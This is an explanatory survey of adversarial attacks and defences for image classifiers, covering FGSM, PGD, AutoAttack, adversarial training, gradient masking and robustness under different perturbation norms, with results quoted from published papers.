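In the best-known demonstration, Goodfellow and colleagues applied FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.007$ to a photograph of a panda. The change was too small to see, but GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, labelled the result a gibbon. They also attacked whole test sets:

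| Network | Images | Budget | Error rate | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The softmax classifier, whose scores are linear, misclassified almost every adversarial example. The maxout network misclassified slightly fewer, but with higher confidence. These results are mainly of historical interest because neither perturbation budget is comparable to the 8/255 that is usual today.

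FGSM was less effective on photographs at more moderate budgets. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used it to attack Inception v3, another ImageNet network, on all 50,000 validation images. A budget of 2/255 halved the network's accuracy, but raising the budget to 32/255 hardly reduced it further. Accuracy approached zero only at 128/255, where the perturbation also made the images unrecognisable to people.

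If the loss were linear, a budget 16 times as large would raise it 16 times as much. The long plateau indicates that the gradient at $x$ is a poor guide to what happens at a distance of 32/255.

### Many small steps

The obvious remedy is to take a small step, compute the gradient again and repeat. Kurakin and colleagues called this the basic iterative method:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{k+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_k + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k, y))\big).$$

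Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the clipping function keeps every coordinate within $\varepsilon$ of its original value and between 0 and 1. They used steps of 1/255, taking 10 steps for a budget of 8/255 and 20 for 16/255, slightly more than a coordinate needs to reach the limit. A coordinate reverses direction when its gradient entry changes sign between steps, so some coordinates may end up changed by less than $\varepsilon$, whereas a single step changes every coordinate by $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$.

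They also introduced a targeted version, which takes repeated steps towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. In "Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale", they compared three attacks on the same Inception v3 network, using 1,000 images and a budget of 16/255. FGSM produced an error rate of 65%, the basic iterative method 78% and the least-likely-class method 100%, to the nearest percent.

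Repeating the step therefore added only 13 points by itself. Changing the target alone also had little effect, since a single step towards the least likely class left a similar network with 29.5% accuracy. The attack fooled the network almost every time only when it combined many steps with a distant target.

### Why the path and the starting point matter

A loss with two coordinates is enough to show how one step can fail where several succeed. Take

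$$J(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2 - 4x_1x_2,$$

and let the attacker start at $(0, 0)$ with a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.5$, so that each coordinate may range from −0.5 to 0.5. The gradient is $(1 - 4x_2,\ 1 - 4x_1)$, which is $(1, 1)$ at the start. The linear approximation predicts that FGSM will raise $J$ by 1. FGSM moves to $(0.5, 0.5)$, where $J = 0.5 + 0.5 - 1 = 0$, and gains nothing.

With steps of 0.125, the attacker first reaches $(0.125, 0.125)$, where $J$ is 0.1875, and then $(0.25, 0.25)$, where $J$ is 0.25. The gradient there is zero, so its sign is also zero and the attack stalls. This point is a saddle rather than a maximum, because $J$ falls if both coordinates move the same way but rises if they move in opposite directions.

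Now start at $(0.2, -0.1)$ and keep the same step size and limits:

| Step | Point | $J$ | Signs of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.18 | +, + |
| 1 | (0.325, 0.025) | 0.318 | +, − |
| 2 | (0.45, −0.1) | 0.53 | +, − |
| 3 | (0.5, −0.225) | 0.725 | +, − |
| 4 | (0.5, −0.35) | 0.85 | +, − |
| 5 | (0.5, −0.475) | 0.975 | +, − |
| 6 | (0.5, −0.5) | 1 | +, − |

The attack reaches the maximum of $J$ over the square. Writing the function as $J = 0.25 - 4(x_1 - 0.25)(x_2 - 0.25)$ shows why. $J$ exceeds 0.25 only when one coordinate is above 0.25 and the other is below it. Two coordinates that start equal receive equal steps, so they stay equal.

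If the attacker picks the starting point uniformly at random from the square, seven starts in eight lead to a corner where $J = 1$. In the remaining eighth, the coordinates are so close together that both cross 0.25 at the same step, cross back at the next, and so on forever. Halving the step size halves the share of starts that fail. With the original step size, trying three random starts and keeping the best result reduces the chance of failure to 1 in 512.

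### Random starts and projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made random starts a standard part of the attack. Their version of PGD starts at a random point within the budget and takes sign steps from there. Under an L-infinity limit, the projection after each step is the same clipping that the basic iterative method uses, so the two attacks differ mainly in where they start. An attacker with enough computing time can repeat the attack from new starts and count it as successful on an image if any run fools the model.

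A network's loss could have many stalling points like the one in the example, and a few random starts might then miss much better solutions. To test this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The runs ended at different perturbations, nearly at right angles to each other, but the final losses fell in a narrow range with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better solutions than PGD.

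They also compared attacks on fixed networks that they had trained on PGD examples. The table gives the accuracy that remained under each attack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 network, budget 8/255 | MNIST network, budget 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 56.1% | 95.6% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% | – |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% | – |
| PGD, 40 steps | – | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | – | 91.8% |
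| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | – | 89.3% |

On CIFAR-10, a single step causes three quarters of the accuracy loss that 20 steps cause, but testing this network with FGSM alone would still overestimate its robust accuracy by ten points. On MNIST, the strongest attack causes about three times as many additional errors as FGSM. Both networks are unusually hard to attack. An MNIST network of the same design with ordinary training fell from 99.2% to 6.4% accuracy under FGSM, so more steps could reduce its accuracy only slightly further.

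### Choosing the step size and the loss

PGD requires the user to choose a step size, and a bad choice makes a defence look stronger than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, observed that the loss usually levels off after a few iterations at a value that depends on the step size, so running the attack for longer does not make up for a poor choice.

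Auto-PGD (APGD) is a version of PGD that adjusts the step size during the attack. It starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$, enough to cross the whole permitted range, and can halve the step size at set checkpoints. In a run of 100 iterations, the first three checkpoints come after 22, 41 and 57 iterations, and later ones are closer together. The attack halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size did not change there. After each halving, it returns to the point with the highest loss so far. Each update also includes a quarter of the previous movement as momentum.

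Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 networks trained to resist L-infinity attacks. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. The PGD version that was most often the best reduced average accuracy to 54.84%, and APGD reduced it to 54.00%. Choosing the step size automatically thus lowered average accuracy by less than one additional percentage point, but it spared users the search for a good value.

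Changing the loss helped more. With cross-entropy, the gradient is almost zero when the network gives the true class a probability of almost 1. A sign-based attack ignores the gradient's size, but computers round very small numbers to exactly zero, and the sign of zero is zero. Multiplying all of a network's logits by a large constant is enough to cause this, without changing any predicted labels.

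The alternative that Croce and Hein propose is the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\text{DLR} = \frac{z_{\text{wrong}} - z_y}{z_{\text{1st}} - z_{\text{3rd}}},$$

where $z_y$ is the logit of the true class, $z_{\text{wrong}}$ is the highest logit of any other class, and $z_{\text{1st}}$ and $z_{\text{3rd}}$ are the largest and third-largest of all the logits. Suppose the true class has a logit of 10 and the next two classes have 8 and 3. The DLR is −2/7, and it remains −2/7 if the logits are 1,000, 800 and 300. Cross-entropy falls from about 0.13 to a number that single-precision arithmetic cannot distinguish from zero. With the DLR loss, APGD left an average accuracy of 48.53% on the 43 networks, more than five points lower than with cross-entropy.

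An attack can fail much more badly on a single network than its average result suggests. A network by Atzmon and colleagues classified 81.30% of unperturbed images correctly and still classified 79.67% correctly under APGD with cross-entropy, so it seemed almost immune. A targeted form of the DLR loss lowered its accuracy to 41.16%.

### AutoAttack

No single attack works on every network, so Croce and Hein combined four into AutoAttack. Two are forms of APGD. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses the targeted DLR loss and tries nine target classes in turn. The third, FAB, is a minimum-norm attack. The last, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes per image and keeps those that help. AutoAttack counts an image as a success if any of the four attacks fools the network on it. All the settings are fixed in advance, so a defender can't weaken the test by choosing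 them badly.

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published networks without random components, 43 trained against L-infinity attacks and six against L2 attacks. For 48 of the networks, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. One CIFAR-10 defence kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD with the cross-entropy loss but 0% under APGD with the targeted DLR loss. On another, FAB had no effect, while Square Attack reduced accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%.

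AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained to 44.04%, less than two points below their own result with 20-step PGD. Their conjecture that gradient attacks would not do much better than PGD was nearly right for this network. The conjecture was less accurate on MNIST, where Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced accuracy to 88.56%, while APGD reduced it only to 90.57%. When an attack that makes random changes beats one that follows the gradient, the gradient is probably misleading.

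Researchers still use AutoAttack as the standard test. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as widely considered the most reliable benchmark. Some researchers now shorten it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), for example, leaves out FAB because it was much less effective than the other attacks on the networks tested.

### Training on FGSM examples

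Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to the training data and keeps generating new ones as the network changes. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM, giving equal weight to the loss on each image and the loss on its perturbed version. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, the maxout network's error rate fell from 89.4% to 17.9% on FGSM examples and from 0.94% to 0.84% on unperturbed digits. Training on random changes of $\pm\varepsilon$ instead left an error rate of 86.2% on FGSM examples, so the improvement came from the direction of the perturbations.

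However, the 17.9% error rate was measured with the same one-step attack that produced the training examples. Kurakin and colleagues repeated the experiment on ImageNet, using single steps towards the least likely class, and then tested the network with several attacks. At a budget of 8/255, adversarial training raised accuracy under the one-step attack from 27.2% to 74.5%, only about three points below the accuracy on unperturbed images. Accuracy under the many-step version of the same attack was 3.0%, barely better than the 1.8% of a network with ordinary training.

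Mądry and colleagues found the same on CIFAR-10, where networks trained on FGSM examples with a budget of 8/255 had no robustness to PGD. With smaller budgets, where the loss stays nearly linear, FGSM finds almost the same perturbations as PGD and is a reasonable attack to train against.

### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested a network on ordinary FGSM examples, its accuracy was higher on FGSM images with a budget of 8/255 (88.7%) than on unperturbed images (76.6%). They called this label leaking. FGSM computes the perturbation from the true label by a simple, predictable rule, so a network trained on many such perturbations can learn to infer the label from them.

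The effect disappeared when they made the examples without the true label or in many steps, so they advised against testing with the usual form of FGSM. They also re-examined the MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues and found that it leaked at most 79 of 10,000 labels, far too few to explain the fall to 17.9%.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes part of this account because it found label leaking even when the attack did not use true labels. It attributes the effect to the geometry of the gradients. In networks trained on one-step examples, the gradient at the perturbed image was slightly negatively correlated with the gradient at the original image for some small budgets. Moving further along the original gradient direction then lowers the loss, so a full step can leave the image easier to classify than before.

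### Gradient masking

The two-coordinate example is an extreme case of this shape. Its gradient is $(1, 1)$ at the start and $(-1, -1)$ at the point where FGSM lands, and the single step does not increase the loss, although another perturbation of the same size increases it by 1. Researchers call it gradient masking when adversarial examples exist but the gradient at the image does not lead to them.

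Training on FGSM examples can produce masking because of what it leaves out. Mądry and colleagues write the aim of adversarial training as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x + \delta, y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the data. The inner maximum covers every permitted perturbation. FGSM training replaces it with the loss at a single corner of the permitted set, the one that the current gradient selects. The network can make the loss small there by becoming robust, or by bending the loss so that the gradient selects a harmless corner. Both satisfy the training objective equally well.

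High accuracy under FGSM can mean that a classifier is robust or that FGSM failed to find adversarial perturbations that exist. Testing with a large perturbation budget sometimes shows which is true. Mądry and colleagues cite a result by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, who reported 70% accuracy under FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.7$. An attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could be that accurate against the strongest allowed attack. FGSM must have failed to find the available perturbations.

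Training on PGD examples makes masking harder, because the loss has to stay low along many paths from many starting points. Kurakin and colleagues had tried training on many-step examples and gained nothing, and they suspected that their networks were too small. Mądry and colleagues found that size does matter, since small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image. Their larger CIFAR-10 network did learn, and it reached the 45.8% in the table above. PGD training is slow because each of the seven attack steps needs its own gradient computation.

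### Catastrophic overfitting and the random start

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, set out to make FGSM training work because it takes much less computation than PGD training. They noticed that when it fails, robust accuracy under PGD rises for a while and then suddenly drops to zero, within a couple of passes through the training data, while accuracy under FGSM continues to improve. They named this catastrophic overfitting.

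Their remedy was to begin each FGSM step from a random point within the budget. They trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 in several ways, each for a budget of 8/255, and tested it with 50-step PGD and ten restarts:

| Attack used in training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, with training stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% |
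| Random start, step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Training with a random start and a step of 10/255 took 12 minutes, while training with PGD took 69 minutes. Tramèr and colleagues had tried a random start earlier, but with a narrower range of starting points and steps half the size. On MNIST, their method gave an average robust accuracy of 34.6% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 36 points. Wong and colleagues' method gave 86.2%, with a standard deviation of less than one point.

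Because many defences had turned out to mask their gradients, Wong and colleagues also checked small MNIST networks by exact verification, which proves whether any permitted perturbation can change the label. At a budget of 0.1, they proved that 96.8% of the test images were safe for the network trained with FGSM and 96.7% for the one trained with PGD. This is much stronger evidence than surviving an attack, because it doesn't depend on the strength of the attack. The method was too slow for larger budgets and for CIFAR-10.

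#### Three explanations

Wong and colleagues attribute the success of the random start to the more varied perturbations it produces in training. Plain FGSM changes every coordinate by $+\varepsilon$, $-\varepsilon$ or, rarely, 0, and a network can learn to resist only those values. A random start adds intermediate values. As evidence, they report that PGD perturbations against overfitted networks contained many intermediate values, whereas those against robust networks were mostly near $\pm\varepsilon$.

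*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues instead that the random start works by making the perturbation shorter, which keeps it where the linear approximation is good. After a uniform random start, a step of $\varepsilon$ and clipping, half the coordinates end at the limit, and the magnitudes of the other half are spread evenly between 0 and $\varepsilon$. Their mean square is $\frac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2 + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{3}\varepsilon^2 = \frac{2}{3}\varepsilon^2$, so the L2 norm is about 82% of what plain FGSM produces. A step of $1.25\varepsilon$ raises this to 89%, and a step of $2\varepsilon$ to 100%.

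That fits the table, in which steps of $\varepsilon$ and $1.25\varepsilon$ (8/255 and 10/255) work and a step of $2\varepsilon$ (16/255) fails. But we can't tell from this which of the two explanations is right, because a step of $2\varepsilon$ also pushes every coordinate to the limit, which removes the variety.

*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) takes a third view, that the random start helps the network recover once overfitting has begun. Its main experiment trained a network with plain FGSM, without a random start, and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever overfitting appeared. The network overfitted and recovered several times but ended up robust, while training with a random start and no PGD overfitted after about 15,000 batches and did not recover. So a random start is neither necessary for FGSM training nor sufficient over a long enough run.

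#### Limits of the remedy

Later experiments confirmed that the random start postpones the collapse. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), the random start delayed it on CIFAR-10 from about the 20th pass through the data to the 70th. Wong and colleagues trained for only 30 passes, which partly explains their success.

Training with a random start also does poorly at larger budgets. "Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training" reports that at 16/255 it reached 22.24% accuracy under PGD, compared with 30.65% for training with ten-step PGD. Even at 8/255, it was slightly less effective than first reported. Croce and Hein measured 43.21% accuracy with AutoAttack on the network for which Wong and colleagues had reported 46.06%.

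*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) used AutoAttack to test several fast training methods over a range of perturbation sizes. One of them, "free" adversarial training, takes FGSM steps and uses the same gradient computation to update both the perturbation and the weights. On CIFAR-10, the resulting model kept 40.23% accuracy at 8/255, 28.04% at 12/255 and 0.00% at 16/255. With ten-step PGD training, accuracy fell more gradually, from 46.95% at 8/255 to 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. The last figure is only slightly above the 10% that a classifier would score on CIFAR-10 under any attack by giving every image the same answer.

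### Robust accuracy in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack and accepts stronger attacks when someone finds them. The usual L-infinity budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

According to "Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword", a WideResNet-94-16 by Bartoldson and colleagues ranked first on CIFAR-10 in mid-2026. An older copy of the leaderboard appears in *Initial Query*, a test question for language models on Nicholas Carlini's website. A 2023 network tops that copy with a robust accuracy of 71.07%, so the best result now is presumably higher. The 2023 network was trained on 50 million synthetic images in addition to the real ones. It classified 93.27% of unperturbed images correctly, so AutoAttack still changed the answer on about a quarter of the images it got right. The 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues has a robust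 accuracy of 44.04% under the same attack and budget.

On ImageNet, *VanillaBench* (2026) gives robust accuracies between 26% and 64% for the networks it covers. One of the strongest, MeanSparse Swin-L, has a robust accuracy of 62.12% and an accuracy of 78.80% on unperturbed images. Croce and Hein measured 27.6% in 2020 for a network by Engstrom and colleagues at the same budget, so the best figure has more than doubled in six years.

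This robustness still comes with some loss of accuracy on unperturbed images. *VanillaBench* compares robust CIFAR-10 networks with normally trained networks of the same design, and none of the robust ones was more accurate on these images. Where the designs matched directly, the robust networks were 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate.

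## Experiments that attack the same model under different norms

A robust accuracy figure applies only to the norm and perturbation budget used to measure it. To see how much depends on that choice, researchers have attacked the same network under several norms, and have attacked networks trained to resist one norm with perturbations limited by another. An attack that minimises one norm usually finds smaller perturbations in that norm than attacks that minimise other norms. Networks trained against L-infinity attacks often fail under L1 attacks.

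### Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack

Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest perturbation that makes a network choose a target class $t$. Like Szegedy and colleagues, they minimise a weighted sum:

$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\ -\kappa\Big),$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$. If $\kappa$ is zero, $f$ stops falling once the target's logit catches up with the highest of the others, and from then on only a smaller perturbation lowers the sum. A positive $\kappa$, called the confidence, makes the attack continue until the target leads by that margin.

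They chose this $f$ from seven candidates. One that used the target's probability instead of its logit succeeded for only 55% of random targets on MNIST. Between an image and an adversarial example, the target's logit rises in nearly a straight line, so its probability barely moves at first and then climbs steeply. A weight $c$ large enough to start the attack is therefore far too large later, when the $f$ term outweighs the penalty on the perturbation's size. With logits, one value of $c$ can work throughout, and a binary search finds the smallest value that succeeds.

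Carlini and Wagner keep pixel values between 0 and 1 by writing each value as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh w_i + 1)$ and optimising $w_i$. They then round the image to the 256 levels of an 8-bit file. Rounding hardly affects an FGSM image with a budget of 0.1, but it can undo perturbations as small as theirs. When it does, they can restore the attack by changing one pixel value at a time.

### From L2 to L0 and L-infinity

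The number of changed pixels is always a whole number, so it has no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack therefore uses their L2 attack repeatedly to eliminate pixels. After each run, it multiplies each pixel's change by the gradient of $f$ at that pixel to estimate how much the pixel contributes to the attack. It then resets the pixel with the smallest contribution to its original value, freezes it, and runs the L2 attack again on the rest. When the L2 attack fails, the L0 attack uses the set of pixels from the last successful run. That set is small, but a smaller one may exist.

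The L-infinity norm has a gradient almost everywhere, but that gradient is nonzero only at the coordinate with the largest change. Suppose the two largest changes are 0.500 and 0.499. Adding $\|\delta\|_\infty$ to the objective penalizes only the first, so a step that reduces the first can increase the second if that lowers $f$. The second may then be the larger, the next step reverses their roles, and the two can oscillate around 0.5 indefinitely. In a photograph, thousands of coordinates may be close to the maximum, and all of them have to shrink before the norm falls much.

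Carlini and Wagner replace the norm with a penalty on every change above a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{minimise } c\,f(x+\delta) + \sum_i \max(|\delta_i| - \tau,\ 0).$$

The L-infinity attack in "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" penalizes the amount by which the absolute value of each change exceeds a threshold (the paper's formula omits the absolute value). This penalty lowers all the large changes together. The threshold starts at 1, and whenever every change is below it, the attack reduces it by 10% and continues from the current solution. Reaching a threshold of 0.01 takes 44 reductions. The attack stops when it can't bring every change below the threshold. FGSM and PGD don't need this procedure because they limit the largest change in advance.

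### How FGSM compares

Carlini and Wagner compared this attack with FGSM and with the iterative method of Kurakin and colleagues on 1,000 images from each dataset. For the two older attacks, they searched for the smallest budget that worked on each image, so a failure means no budget worked. The table gives the mean L-infinity norm of the successful perturbations, with the success rate in brackets.

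| Network and goal | Carlini and Wagner | Iterative sign steps | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, random target | 0.16 (100%) | 0.19 (100%) | 0.26 (42%) |
| CIFAR-10, random target | 0.013 (100%) | 0.014 (100%) | 0.029 (51%) |
| Inception v3, any wrong label | 0.004 (100%) | 0.004 (100%) | 0.004 (100%) |
| Inception v3, random target | 0.006 (100%) | 0.01 (99%) | 0.064 (2%) |
| Inception v3, least likely target | 0.01 (100%) | 0.03 (98%) | – (0%) |

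On Inception v3, FGSM does as well as the other attacks when any wrong label will do, but it is almost useless when the attacker needs a particular one. Repeating the sign step removes most of that weakness. The iterative method comes close to the much slower optimisation on the small images and falls clearly behind only for the hard targets on ImageNet. According to the paper's abstract, the new attacks are never worse than older ones. However, the results include one exception, the easiest target on CIFAR-10, where the iterative method needs a mean change of 0.0078 and the new attack needs 0.0092.

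The paper also claims that flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel value can make Inception v3 give an image any desired label. A single 8-bit step (0.0039) matches the mean of 0.004 for untargeted attacks. FGSM achieves the same mean. For random targets the mean is about one and a half steps, and for the least likely target about two and a half, so a one-step change is typical only when any wrong label will do. (Flipping the lowest bit also isn't quite the same as moving one step in a chosen direction, because it always raises even values and lowers odd ones.)

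On the same network, the L0 attack changed an average of 410 pixels for a random target, about 0.5% of the image, and 5,200 for the least likely target. Switching to the least likely target multiplied the L0 size by nearly 13, the L2 norm by 2.3 (from 0.96 to 2.22) and the L-infinity norm by less than two. The measured increase in difficulty therefore depends on the norm, although some of the growth in L0 could come from the attack's imperfect elimination of pixels.

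How much a defence appears to help can also depend on the norm. Defensive distillation trains a second network on the first one's softened probabilities, which makes its logits so large that gradients of the usual loss round to zero. FGSM and other older attacks failed on such networks, but all three new attacks succeeded on every image. For random targets on CIFAR-10, distillation raised the perturbation's average L2 norm from 0.33 to 0.60 and its average L-infinity norm from 0.013 to 0.023, but the average number of changed pixels rose only from 13 to 15.

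### The elastic-net attack

Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, add an L1 penalty to Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack:

$$\text{minimise } c\,f(x+\delta) + \beta\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n.$$

Statisticians call this mixture of penalties an elastic net. The squared penalty pushes the change in each coordinate towards zero with a force proportional to the size of the change, so it has little effect on small changes. The L1 penalty pushes with the same force at every size and can reduce a small change to exactly zero. Setting $\beta = 0$ recovers the L2 attack.

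The L1 penalty is not differentiable at zero, so the tanh substitution works poorly with it. The elastic-net attack (EAD) instead takes a gradient step on the other two terms and then shrinks each pixel's change from the original image. Changes of magnitude at most $\beta$ become zero, and larger ones move toward zero by $\beta$. If $\beta$ is 0.01, a change of 0.004 becomes zero and a change of −0.05 becomes −0.04. Of the successful images it finds, the attack keeps the one whose perturbation has the smallest L1 norm or the smallest combined penalty.

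Chen and colleagues compared attacks on three datasets, with a random wrong class as the target. The table gives the mean perturbation norms for three attacks that succeeded on every image. EAD selects the adversarial image whose perturbation has the smallest L1 norm.

| Dataset and attack | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, EAD | **6.07** | 0.613 | 0.170 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack | 13.62 | **0.392** | 0.044 |
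| CIFAR-10, iterative sign steps | 33.3 | 0.680 | **0.018** |
| ImageNet, EAD | **40.9** | 1.598 | 0.293 |
| ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack | 232.2 | **0.705** | 0.030 |
| ImageNet, iterative sign steps | 864.2 | 2.079 | **0.010** |

On ImageNet, as on MNIST, each attack produces the smallest perturbations in the norm it targets. EAD's perturbations on ImageNet have a mean L1 norm 21 times smaller than those of the sign steps, but an L-infinity norm 29 times larger. All three attacks always succeed, so success rates alone would not distinguish them.

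Changing $\beta$ produces the same trade-off within a single attack. On MNIST, raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.01 reduced the mean L1 norm from 22.6 to 13.6 and increased the L-infinity norm from 0.51 to 0.85, without lowering the attack's success rate.

### Attacking an L-infinity defence outside its limit

Mądry and colleagues invited others to attack their MNIST network but allowed changes of at most 0.3 per pixel, the budget they had trained it for. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, dropped the limit. They made adversarial examples from 1,000 test digits on three undefended networks of the same design and then showed them to the defended one. They tuned the budget of PGD in steps of 0.1 and the confidence of the optimisation attacks. These are the best results for random targets:

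| Attack | Success | Mean L1 | Mean L2 | Mean L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 68.5% | 188.3 | 8.95 | 0.60 |
| PGD without a random start | 75.1% | 144.5 | 7.41 | 0.92 |
| Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, confidence 50 | 92.9% | 117.5 | 8.04 | 0.99 |
| EAD, confidence 50 | 98.5% | 93.5 | 7.71 | 1.00 |

EAD succeeded more often than PGD with half the total change, but it moved some pixels across their whole range, more than three times the limit. The result therefore does not contradict Mądry and colleagues' claim. PGD also exceeded the limit, with a budget large enough to turn every digit uniform grey. When Sharma and Chen tried to train the network against PGD with budgets of 0.4 and above, its accuracy was about 11%, roughly what it would score by giving every digit the same label.

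The L1 norm of 93.5 is not small either. The average brightness of an MNIST pixel is about 0.13, so the pixel values of a typical digit add up to roughly 102. A perturbation of that size could erase most of the digit.

The L1 penalty explains only part of EAD's advantage over PGD. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which has no L1 penalty, beat PGD by 24 percentage points with a smaller L2 norm, and adding the penalty raised success by another six points. The optimisation attacks ran for 9,000 iterations per image, compared with 40 for PGD, and their confidence setting let them push examples well past the decision boundary of the undefended networks.

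If any wrong label counts as success, the two attacks succeeded about equally often, with PGD at 99.9% and EAD, at confidence 50, at 99.6%. EAD still made a much smaller total change, with a mean L1 norm of 57.7 against 270.5 for PGD. The experiment is good evidence that the largest change an attack makes to any pixel is a poor predictor of its total change. It is weaker evidence about the defended network, because the attacks never used that network's gradients and needed large perturbations to transfer.

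### Networks trained for one norm

A direct attack on such a network needs much less L1 change. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained MNIST networks of the same design against one norm at a time and attacked each under all three. The last column gives union accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every attack.

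| Trained against | L-infinity, 0.3 | L2, 2 | L1, 10 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% | 8.5% | 12.4% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 91.1% | 11.3% | 12.1% | 6.8% |
| L2 | 0.4% | 71.8% | 68.0% | 0.4% |
| L1 | 0.0% | 50.6% | 78.5% | 0.0% |

Training against L-infinity attacks gave no protection against L1 attacks and almost none against L2 attacks. Training against L1 attacks helped against L2 attacks, and vice versa, but neither helped against L-infinity attacks.

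The L-infinity network is robust because its first layer contains filters that ignore pixel values below 0.3. This works on MNIST because most of each image is black background, and an attacker who may add at most 0.3 to a black pixel cannot activate these filters. An L1 or L2 attacker can raise a few pixels past the threshold, but the filters have zero gradient below it, so the gradient does not show which pixels to raise. Gradient attacks alone therefore overstate the network's robustness to L2 perturbations. Under the L2 limit, its accuracy was 78.1% against PGD but 14.0% against an attack that uses only predicted labels.

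Colour photographs have fewer black pixels to exploit this way, and robustness transfers between norms better on them, though unevenly. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh trained one network against L-infinity changes of 4/255 and another against L1 changes of about 7.8. The L-infinity-trained network kept 71.0% accuracy under the L-infinity attack and 16.4% under the L1 attack. The L1-trained network kept 66.2% under the L1 attack and 53.4% under the L-infinity attack. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) found that a leading L1 attack on some L-infinity-trained networks lost more than 5% of its successes when large changes to single values were capped, so the attack depends on such changes.

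The weakness persists in newer networks. *Auto-ART* (2026) compares the results of ten RobustBench networks under L-infinity with their results under several norms. The average over norms was 12.3 percentage points below the L-infinity figure, and the worst case was 23.5 points below. L1 attacks did the most damage to networks trained for L-infinity.

A defence that cleans an image before classifying it appears to be an exception to the poor transfer between norms. According to *AMRM-Pure* (2026), the defence's best version, tuned only against L-infinity attacks, kept 65.11% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under L1 attacks and 73.57% under L2 attacks. If stronger attacks confirm these measurements, which come from the developers themselves, poor transfer is a weakness of adversarial training more than of L-infinity defences in general.

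### Why robustness to two norms can conflict

Tramèr and Boneh prove that, in a simple artificial problem, no classifier can resist both L-infinity and L1 attacks. The label $y$ is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label most of the time, and many weak features follow normal distributions with variance 1 and a small mean that has the same sign as the label.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features with a mean of $0.02y$. Their sum has a mean of $200y$ and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label about 98% of the time. An L-infinity attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.04 can move the mean of the sum to $-200y$, so that its sign usually gives the wrong label, but such small changes can't flip the strong feature. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature but can move the sum by only 2. A classifier could therefore resist the L-infinity attacker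 by using the strong feature or the L1 attacker by using the weak ones.

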